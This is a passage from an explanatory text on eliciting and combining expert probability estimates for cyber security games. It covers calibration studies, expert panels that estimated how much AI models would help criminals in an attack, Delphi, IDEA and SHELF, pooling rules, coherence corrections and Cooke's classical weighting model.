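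- Holm and Sommestad ran each exploit as it came, following a fixed plan, to find out whether an attacker without skill could succeed by pressing buttons. The survey asked about an attack that the respondent would carry out, and a skilled person who fails can adjust the exploit.
- The survey told respondents that the attacker had an exploit for a flaw on the machine. In the 2017 test, an automated scanner suggested which exploits to try, and scanners sometimes report flaws that aren't there.
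- The 2017 test made about six attempts per machine. If the eight successes were on eight different machines, 3.9% of the machines fell, which is six times the rate per attempt.

An expert could correctly put an adaptable professional's chance of success at 43% and an unskilled attacker's at under 1%. The test shows how much the description of the attacker matters. Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not tune their tools. If a question doesn't specify the attacker's skill, an expert could honestly answer anywhere from under 1% to 43%.

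### Whether credentials identify good estimators

Analysts usually choose experts by job title, years of experience or reputation, and some also ask experts to rate themselves. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, tested whether such indicators go with good calibration, using four surveys on different areas of cyber security with 271 respondents in all. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. People who rated themselves highly did tend to have more experience, so the self-ratings weren't arbitrary.

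The only useful sign of good calibration was consensus, meaning how closely a person's answers matched everyone else's. The correlation between the two was moderate, averaging 0.407 over the four surveys, and accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in calibration between people. Consensus can also mislead, because if most experts make the same mistake, an expert who avoids it will appear the least reliable.

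These results are evidence against weighting experts by self-rated expertise, which Shaffer and Voicu do. Weighting by expertise seemed to help in the 2012 follow-up, but that study had only 15 respondents.

For *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), Luca Allodi, who studied the RuMarket prices, and several colleagues asked 73 people to rate the severity of 30 software flaws in 90 minutes, using the standard scoring system and a short description of each flaw. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. None had used this version of the scoring system before. The researchers compared the answers with the official ones from the committee that maintains the system.

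Each rating has seven parts, two of which have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time on those. One is whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The untrained students got this wrong 47% of the time, and the security students and the professionals each got it wrong 35% of the time. The other is whether the attack needs a user to do something, such as open a file. Both groups of students got this wrong 45% of the time, and the professionals 28%.

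That second part was the only one of the seven on which professionals clearly did better than the security students. Security training helped on most of the other parts, but several additional years of work experience made little visible difference.

Particular skills seemed to matter more than seniority, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only the 13 professionals who described their background. Those who knew attack techniques had almost 60% lower odds of error on the two parts that concern how an attack works. Each year of experience reduced the odds of error by roughly 20% on two other parts, which concern users and their privileges. An analyst who needs the chance of passing a firewall may therefore do better to ask someone who has attacked firewalls than the most senior person available.

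Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. It did reflect training to some extent, as the security students and the professionals were confident in about half of their ratings and the untrained students in about a quarter. But one untrained student was confident in a rating for a flaw in Windows fax software after getting all seven parts of it wrong.

The test is limited evidence about penetration probabilities because participants rated severity, not probability, and the official answers are a committee's judgement rather than a record of what attackers managed to do. Most of the errors were also small, and the overall scores were close to the official ones. The participants worked quickly from brief descriptions, which probably hurt the professionals most, since at work they could look up the system concerned. Still, other tests have found something similar. In one experiment the researchers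 cite, people with more years in security found fewer flaws in program code.

### Two panels with the same evidence

An analyst who can't identify the best expert by seniority or confidence needs to know whether careful experts with the same information reach similar answers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) unintentionally tested this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* when they split one workshop into two panels, mainly to keep the discussions small.

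The experts at the workshop estimated how much an AI model would help criminals with one stage of an attack on a large company, in which the criminals have already got in through a deceptive email and now develop and install malware. They received a baseline from another study, in which professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of tests for AI models. For each puzzle, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve.

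Each expert gave an estimate alone, discussed it with their panel for five minutes and then revised it. The table shows each panel's average revised estimate, calculated from the published answers. The first column gives the time the fastest human team took to solve the puzzle.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Panel A | Panel B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
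| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The average gap is 16.6 points. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which puts the same questions to language models, also reports this figure. Suppose this stage were the only obstacle to a prize of $1 million and the attack cost $500,000. The attacker would lose $120,000 on average with Panel B's last estimate but gain about $217,000 with Panel A's, so a defender would expect an attack and prepare for it only if they relied on Panel A.

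Panel A argued that a model that solves hard problems would help many criminal groups a great deal because they lack technical skill. Panel B thought the puzzles were too self-contained to reveal much, because writing malware for a real network involves many connected problems. It also argued that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI model. Both panels' arguments are sensible. Experiments that measure how much better attackers do with a model's help could settle the matter, but more puzzles of the same kind would not.

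Within each panel, the experts agreed closely. Panel B's last two pairs of answers were 33% and 33%, then 38% and 38%. An analyst who had held only one workshop might have taken this consensus for a sign of accuracy. Holm and colleagues found a link between consensus and calibration in surveys, but it may not hold for people who have just persuaded each other to agree.

The estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from only five people, three in Panel A and two in Panel B, and a different split might have produced a smaller gap. Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, but two could not attend, two more left halfway, and the researchers removed the answers of another two who had misread the question.

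Misreading probably affected more than those two. During the session, participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. One expert in Panel B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. A drop that large seems more likely to reflect a corrected misunderstanding than a change of mind about AI.

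The order of the puzzles may also have affected the estimates. The puzzles went from easiest to hardest, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Order can't fully explain the estimates, since Panel A's average fell slightly at the third puzzle. One of its members thought that puzzle was more tedious than difficult, so at least some of the experts were responding to the content. Giving each expert the puzzles in a different order would separate the effect of order from the effect of content.

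### Asking the same expert twice

A researcher can measure the noise in one expert's answers by asking the same question twice. This takes some care, because people who remember their first answer will repeat it.

Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) tested how consistent experts' estimates are for software projects in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. Over three months, seven experienced professionals estimated how many hours each of 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks appeared twice, without the participants being told. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, so the experts were fairly consistent about which tasks were larger but much less consistent about how many hours they would take.

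Programmers estimating their own kind of work have an easier task than a red team estimating a stranger's work. At the food factory, lowering the estimate for attack 1 against defence 1 by four hours, or 1.5%, would have changed the attacker's best reply, as the small cut in the labour rate did. Grimstad and Jørgensen found far more variation than that within one person's estimates.

An analyst can run a similar check in a long questionnaire by repeating a few questions near the end with the details in a different order. The analyst can also ask an expert to rank several attacks by difficulty, then rate each step of those attacks separately. If the expert ranks one attack as the hardest but rates all of its steps as easy, the analyst should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as steps that are easy to carry out but hard to hide when combined. Neither check shows that an estimate is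 accurate, because an expert can give the same wrong estimate each time.

### How estimates go out of date

An expert asked for the same estimate twice should sometimes give a different answer, because the world has changed. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software frameworks, originally built for testing defences, in which AI agents carry out the work. They keep costs down by using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Compared with human attackers who lack them, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from their failures.

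Suppose that in the summer of 2026 an expert correctly told a company to expect ten attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the company has a 40% chance of at least one breach in a year. If the number of attempts doubled within months, that chance would rise to 64%, and the expert's estimate would be out of date even though it was correct when made. The doubling is only an illustration, because the NCSC gave no figure for the rise.

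A rise like this changes some inputs to a security game more than others. The NCSC observed that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker did not already have. This suggests that the cost of an attack has fallen more than the chance of success per attempt has risen, although nonstop searching with these tools will probably find some openings that a person would have missed.

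Cheaper labour would matter if the food factory had installed defence 1. Halving the attacker's hours would raise the payoff of attack 1 from 428 to 564, well above that of attack 2, and lower the defender's payoff from 435 to 235. With defence 4, attack 1 would still lose the attacker money and the defender would still get 486. A defender who expects attacks to get cheaper therefore has a reason to prefer defence 4 that the original payoff table doesn't show.

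Official forecasts anticipated the direction of change but gave no rate that a modeller could enter in a game. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it again expected attacks to become more frequent and more intense.

The 2025 assessment also called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". On the scale that UK government analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so the assessment did not rule such attacks out. The rise in attacks in November 2026 doesn't refute it, since the attackers were using known weaknesses and familiar techniques. But a modeller who kept the old attack rate until 2027 because of the assessment would have set it too low, because simple attacks can increase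 without anyone automating the advanced ones.

Even experts who monitor attacks can be late to notice a change. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that vendors were finding far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. If the two statements describe the same change, which they may not, a well-informed expert could have given an out-of-date answer for about two months.

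The NCSC now revises its view often. In November 2026 it published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment extending to 2028, before the period covered by its previous assessment had ended. In December it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that advances in AI change "the risk calculus for all organisations".

How quickly an estimate goes out of date depends partly on the question. Murray and colleagues' malware workshop produced a headline figure of 30% to 35% for criminals helped by "current" AI models (those of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1). That figure was out of date as soon as better models appeared. The estimates behind it will last longer because each applies to any model that can solve a given puzzle. An analyst can test a new model on the puzzles and look up the matching estimate, though the disagreement between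 the panels remains.

Measurements also become outdated. Eight of the 1,223 attempts (0.65%) succeeded in a test where nobody adjusted an exploit after it failed. Novices can now use software that learns from its failures, so that rate is a poor guide to their current abilities.

An analyst who can't question the experts again can at least give their old answers less weight. For the earlier beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 9, halving both numbers keeps the mean at 0.25 but widens the distribution, giving it the weight of six trials instead of 12. If the company then stages 20 attacks and 10 succeed, the mean rises to 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the undiscounted opinion. Someone still has to judge how much to discount. Halving might be about right for a two-year-old estimate of how often a guard notices an intruder, but far too small a discount for an equally old estimate of what an attacker's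 software can do.

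## Group procedures and ways of combining estimates

Each cell of a payoff table holds one number per player, so an analyst who questions several experts must combine their answers. The analyst can question the experts separately and combine their answers with a formula, called a pooling rule, or have them talk until they agree on a joint answer. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls these mathematical and behavioural aggregation. Most commonly used procedures mix the two.

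Suppose three experts put the chance that a ransomware crew gets past a company's firewall at 2%, 10% and 50%. The analyst should find out why the estimates differ before combining them, because the third expert may have assumed that the crew had already stolen a password.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (1963) describe one of its first uses, in which seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut US munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds of questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. No such attack ever took place, so it is not known whether the later answers were more accurate.

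A Delphi study usually goes like this:

1. Each expert answers alone.
2. The analyst sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them.
3. Each expert keeps or revises their answer, again alone.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers are close enough, or for a fixed number of rounds.

In the Delphi method, the experts never talk to each other, so a junior engineer can disagree with a famous one without repercussions. There is no settled threshold for consensus. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies have defined it as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and then combining the final answers with a formula.

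IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first study the question and answer it privately, usually in the four-step format that Murray and colleagues used. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, stress that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning, not to produce consensus. In the firewall example, someone would probably notice the stolen password during this discussion.

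The guide also recommends holding back background data until after the first round. Experts can still look up base rates themselves, but they don't all anchor on the same figure from the briefing.

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also starts with private judgements, but it ends with a single distribution that the group agrees on. Each expert might use the roulette method, which *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes as placing chips in bins to form a histogram. With 20 chips, each chip stands for a probability of 5%. The facilitator then shows the group the individual distributions, explores their differences and tries to bring the experts to agreement. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. After hearing the three firewall experts, such an observer might choose a distribution that none of them holds, with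 most of the probability below 15% and some around 50%.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the experts talk? | No | Yes, between two private estimates | Yes, until they settle on one distribution |
| Where does the final figure come from? | Convergence, or a formula | A formula | The group, led by a facilitator |
| Main danger | A misunderstanding may never come to light | A forceful speaker can sway the second estimates | Real disagreement can vanish from the result |

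Soares and colleagues wrote their advice for healthcare, but it applies fairly well to security games. They consider group consensus useful when little evidence exists and the experts need to draw on one another's knowledge. They warn that consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow, and that SHELF's impartial observer prevents this only if the facilitator is experienced.

Consensus is also risky when the experts have a stake in the answer, which is common in a small field. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a medical trial for which three neurologists gave estimates. Two of them had helped write the trial's funding application. A company that asks its own staff about its firewall will have the same problem.

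IDEA looks like the best default for a security game, because experts can correct misunderstandings and the analyst still has each expert's separate answers to run through the model.

### Accuracy and agreement

The atomic bomb estimates converged, but it is easy to make estimates converge without making them more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions about Switzerland five times. Some of the students saw other people's answers between rounds. These students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but their average answer did not become more accurate.

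Those students saw numbers without reasons, and they never discussed the questions. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, and the results were more encouraging. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and almanac questions, so they are better evidence about the procedure than about experts.

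Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on questions closer to an expert's work. They asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. The researchers could later check 13 of these. The participants worked in eight groups and discussed the questions by email.

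Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. For the median person, 67% of the changes were improvements. The groups gained less, because usually only one or two members changed their answer to a given question. When a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

The groups' ranges improved more clearly. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, and the later ranges were no wider. Some of the biggest individual gains came from correcting misunderstandings. During the discussion, one participant lowered a prediction of 60 starfish per two-minute survey to 0.6, and the surveyors later counted 0.14 per survey.

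The study had no control group, so the participants might have improved just as much if Hemming and colleagues had only asked them to reconsider. But reconsidering alone seems unlikely to explain corrections as large as the one from 60 to 0.6.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found a larger benefit from group discussion in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. At a live event, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers given before the discussion.

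Security experts may have less knowledge to draw on in a discussion than people answering general knowledge questions. In a group of five, someone may know roughly how tall the Eiffel Tower is, or how to work it out, but possibly no one in a group of security experts knows how often attackers get past a certain firewall. The result is still a good reason to run several separate small groups. If Murray and colleagues had put everyone in their malware workshop into one room, they might have got one confident answer instead of two conflicting ones.

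The groups don't have to be large. In the reef study, groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 people combined. Hemming and colleagues also advise against asking experts more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, because they get tired.

Group procedures and ways of combining estimates don't guarantee accuracy. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials on rare diseases, recommends checking the experts' distribution against the trial's results when they become available. A company can similarly check its experts' estimates by staging attacks on itself.

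### Practice and training

Analysts often have experts practise on trivia before the real questions, because trivia answers are easy to check. Practice reduces overconfidence, as it did for the business students Alpert and Raiffa tested, but their ranges were still much too narrow afterwards.

In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had participants make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback every time. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result. An analyst therefore has little reason to spend weeks on practice questions.

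The skill carried over only partly. Participants did modestly better on several related kinds of probability task and no better on two others, though all of these tasks resembled the training much more than a question about firewalls would.

Better evidence for security comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than an untrained group in each of four years. The questions concerned real geopolitical events, some of which depended on what an adversary would do. Besides calibration, the training taught people to look for base rates and average different estimates, so the whole gain can't be credited to practice with probabilities.

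No study described here trained security experts on trivia and then scored their estimates about attacks. The training seems likely to improve their ranges, since it teaches people how wide a range has to be when they don't know the answer. An expert who learns this may replace "5% to 15%" with "2% to 40%", and the analyst will then test values that might change the recommended defence. The expert's best guess may be as wrong as before, because practising on trivia doesn't show how often a firewall fails.

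### Pooling three estimates

The three firewall experts might discuss the question, agree on what it means and still answer 2%, 10% and 50%. The analyst can then combine their estimates using one of several pooling rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the estimates and divide by three | 20.7% |
| Median | Take the middle estimate | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Multiply the three odds, take the cube root and convert back | 11.6% |

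The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Here they are 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Their product is 0.00227, and the cube root of that is 0.131. Dividing 0.131 by 1.131 converts these odds back to a probability of 11.6%.

The mean, also called a linear pool with equal weights, suits a defender who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Payoffs rise in proportion to the chance of success, so the payoff at the mean of 20.7% equals the average of the payoffs under the three estimates. This holds only if the attacker would act the same way under all three.

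The median is useful when one answer may be a mistake or an exaggeration and the analyst can't check with the expert. If the 50% had been 90%, the mean would have risen to 34% and the median would have stayed at 10%. But using the median also means ignoring an expert who has a good reason for a high answer.

The geometric mean of the odds treats a change from 1% to 2% as about as important as one from 10% to 18%, which makes sense for small probabilities. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues applied a version of it to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common rules. Their version also pushes the result further from 50%, because it assumes that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. That step is hard to justify when the experts have read the same threat reports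 or have just persuaded one another in discussion. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) makes a related criticism of IDEA, whose usual pooling rules assume that the experts' judgements are independent.

This rule is also very sensitive to answers near zero. If the lowest estimate were 0.02% instead of 2%, the result would fall from 11.6% to 2.7%, while the mean would hardly change. A single answer of exactly zero, like the food factory red team's answer on the USB ban, makes the result zero regardless of the other answers.

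#### When the attacker's choice depends on who is right

Suppose the attack costs the crew $150,000, and success would bring them $1 million and cost the company the same amount. With the mean, the crew expects to gain about $57,000, so the game predicts an attack and an average loss to the company of $207,000. With the median or the geometric mean of the odds, the crew expects to lose money, so the game predicts no attack and no need for a defence.

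If the crew knows its own chances of success, all three results are wrong. The crew would attack if the 50% estimate were correct and stay away if either of the lower ones were. A defender who thinks the experts equally likely to be right should therefore expect an attack with probability one third. Half of such attacks would succeed, so the average loss is $167,000. The company should not pay $180,000 for a control that stops the attack completely, although using the mean would have led it to do so.

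The analyst can avoid this error by solving the game separately for each expert and only then averaging the results.

#### Averages that nobody believes

Averaging too early also causes errors when an attack has several stages. Suppose one expert thinks that crews pass each of three stages 20% of the time, and another says 80%. If the analyst averages the experts at every stage, a crew has a 50% chance at each and a 12.5% chance overall. Multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 0.8% and 51.2%, which average 26%. The 12.5% is too low, as in the earlier example with skilled and unskilled attackers, because whichever expert is right about the first stage is probably right about the others too.

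Ranges need similar care. If one expert says 5% to 15% and another says 55% to 65%, averaging the ends gives 30% to 40%, which overlaps neither expert's range. Hemming and colleagues averaged ranges this way in their reef study, and the method does little harm when the ranges overlap. A linear pool of the two full distributions keeps the peaks near 10% and 60%, so the analyst can see that the experts disagree about something basic. If they disagree about whether the firewall's new filter works, for example, testing the filter would be more useful than any pooling rule.

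### Repairing incoherent answers

An expert's answers sometimes break the rules of probability, and an analyst can correct them without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose an analyst asks an expert how the next successful intruder will get in, and the expert gives email 60%, an unpatched server 50% and an insider 20%. If these are the only routes and each intruder uses just one, the answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%.

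One correction divides each answer by the total, which gives about 46%, 38% and 15%. Another uses the coherent set of answers closest to the originals, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Here it takes 10 points off each answer, giving 50%, 40% and 10%. The two methods differ most, in relative terms, on the least likely route, which could matter to a company deciding whether to watch for insiders.

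David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested such corrections on intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. The analysts judged which of four tribes a person belonged to, using evidence from which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. One group had just been trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence organisations recommend for weighing evidence against several explanations. The other group used no particular method and was slightly more accurate and more coherent.

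The statistical corrections worked much better than the training. When Mandel and colleagues made each analyst's answers coherent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. Part of that gain came from averaging, so correcting incoherence alone would achieve less. The task also suited this correction unusually well, because every analyst had to give four probabilities that should add up to 100%.

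A single probability for a breach can't be incoherent, so an analyst who wants to correct for incoherence has to ask each expert related questions. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) did this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They used the extra answers to adjust each person's forecasts and to give coherent people more weight, which improved on a plain average by up to 30%.

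Automatic correction can conceal a misunderstanding. The expert in the earlier example gave an attacker a 0.3 chance of passing the firewall but a 0.4 chance of passing both the firewall and the login. The nearest coherent answers are 0.35 and 0.35, but these imply that the login never stops an attacker who has passed the firewall, which the expert almost certainly doesn't believe. It is better to point out the contradiction and ask again, and to use the formula only if the expert is no longer available.

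Pooling can also make coherent estimates incoherent. Suppose three experts each assign attack probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to the same three routes, and every route gets each figure once. The median for every route is then 30%, so the medians add up to 90% instead of 100%. The mean doesn't have this problem, because averages of coherent estimates are always coherent.

### Nine experts on ransomware

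Murray and colleagues used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help the ransomware crew in their scenario of an attack on a small company. They invited 43 cyber security experts who had an established record or had joined similar studies, and nine took part. Experts who accept may differ from those who decline, for instance by having stronger views about AI.

The experts had a heavy workload of up to 50 estimates, each made in the four-step format and with written reasons. The model had ten inputs, including the number of crews, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of passing each stage and the damage from a successful attack. As in the malware workshop, the experts estimated each input once for each of five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, assuming that task was the hardest the crew's AI model could do. To reduce the work, Murray and colleagues left out any input whose probability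 was already at least 85% without AI.

The experts answered in their own time, then met in an online workshop to discuss their estimates and reasons. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion. Each expert then gave a final set of estimates alone. Murray and colleagues say that a study of this kind takes weeks or months. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe expert elicitation as costly and slow, and add that people who understand both AI and the type of attack are especially scarce.

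#### Ranges and disagreement

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Someone who knows that equally informed colleagues disagree has a reason to be less certain. The correlation between width and distance was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. The width of a range therefore indicated disagreement with the group fairly well for some experts and hardly at all for others.

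A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was overconfident. An expert with a narrow range far from the group may know something the others don't, and Murray and colleagues point out that all nine could be far from the truth. A high correlation may not mean much either if the calculation mixed dollar amounts and probabilities without adjusting for scale. Dollar amounts have wider ranges and larger disagreements because the numbers are bigger, so some correlation would appear even for an expert who gave no thought to the group.

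Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of crews or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI tasks got harder, while that about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

One expert gave an oddly low value, only a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made attackers much worse off. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline. Another expert's answers were also odd because they were identical for all five difficulty levels of one input. This expert may have been careless, or may have judged that the tasks had no bearing on that input, much as Panel B in the malware workshop doubted that hacking puzzles revealed much. A simple program could flag both patterns while the experts were still available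 to explain them.

#### From nine sets of answers to one result

Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's answer for each input. They then picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and drew all ten inputs from that expert's distributions, rather than averaging the experts input by input. Repeating this many times produced a linear pool of nine complete views of the attack. An expert who is pessimistic about every stage stays pessimistic throughout a draw, which avoids the error in the example with 20% and 80%.

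This doesn't deal with links between the inputs that one expert estimates. If AI turns out to be better at writing malware than the expert thought, it will probably also be better at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues note that ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related. Most current models treat inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

The nine experts' combined estimate of annual damage was very skewed. A small share of simulated draws with enormous damage pulled the mean above three quarters of the results, so reporting the mean would give a very different picture of the experts' views than reporting the median.

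Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The advice covers all nine of their attack scenarios, only one of which had a human panel. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as judging which risk to deal with first. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still rank countermeasures in the same order.

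With estimates from nine experts, an analyst can solve the security game nine times, once with each expert's answers. If the same defence is best every time, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the choice, although they could all be wrong in the same direction. If the best defence changes from expert to expert, the analyst can look for the input responsible and spend the remaining time and money on improving that estimate.

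## Testing experts and weighting them by their scores

When experts' answers lead to different defences, the analyst must decide how much to trust each expert. Holm and colleagues found in their surveys of cyber security experts that seniority and self-rated knowledge are poor guides. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do well. Analysts have since applied his method, called the classical model, to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

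### Scores and weights

Each expert answers the questions of interest and some seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. At a company, one seed question might be how many of 200 employees will click on a fake phishing email that the security team plans to send next month. For every question, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

These values divide the possible answers into four bins. An expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 clicks gives a 5% chance that the number is 10 or lower, 45% that it is between 10 and 20, 45% that it is between 20 and 40, and 5% that it is above 40. Over many seed questions, the true answers should fall into the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

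Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how well the true answers match these percentages with the statistic

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

where N is the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in each bin (an empty bin adds nothing). T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such a statistic gets by chance. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability, read from this curve, that someone with correct percentiles would get a T at least as large.

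Three experts who each answer ten seed questions might score as follows.

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

C's ranges should have missed about one true answer in ten, and they missed six.

The chi-square curve is only approximate with so few questions. No possible set of counts is closer to the ideal than A's, so an exact calculation would give A a score of 1 instead of 0.83. It would give C 0.0015 instead of 0.0018, so the conclusion about C would not change.

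An expert can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. If five true answers fall in each of the two middle bins and none outside, the accuracy score is 0.55, even if the ranges are too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the range between the lowest and highest values that any expert gave, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and usually adds 10% at each end. The information in one expert's answer is

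0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that the expert's four bins take up. If the range runs from 0 to 100 clicks, the answer 10, 20 and 40 has an information score of 0.88. The answer 15, 20 and 25 gives a range a third as wide and scores 1.79. An expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

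Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score. The table adds plausible information scores for the three experts. C has the highest because C gave the narrowest ranges.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 63.6% |
| B | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 36.1% |
| C | 0.0018 | 2.5 | 0.0045 | 0.3% |

C's high information score barely raises C's weight. The weights depend mostly on accuracy, because accuracy scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of about three. Cooke intended this, and uses information mainly to separate experts who are about equally accurate.

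The full model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off. Cooke includes the cut-off so that, in the long run, experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. (With only ten questions, an expert might gain slightly by giving ranges a little narrower than they believe, because information rises while accuracy hardly falls.) This reasoning doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different levels, pooling the remaining experts at each one and scoring the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the level at which the pool's product of accuracy and information is highest.

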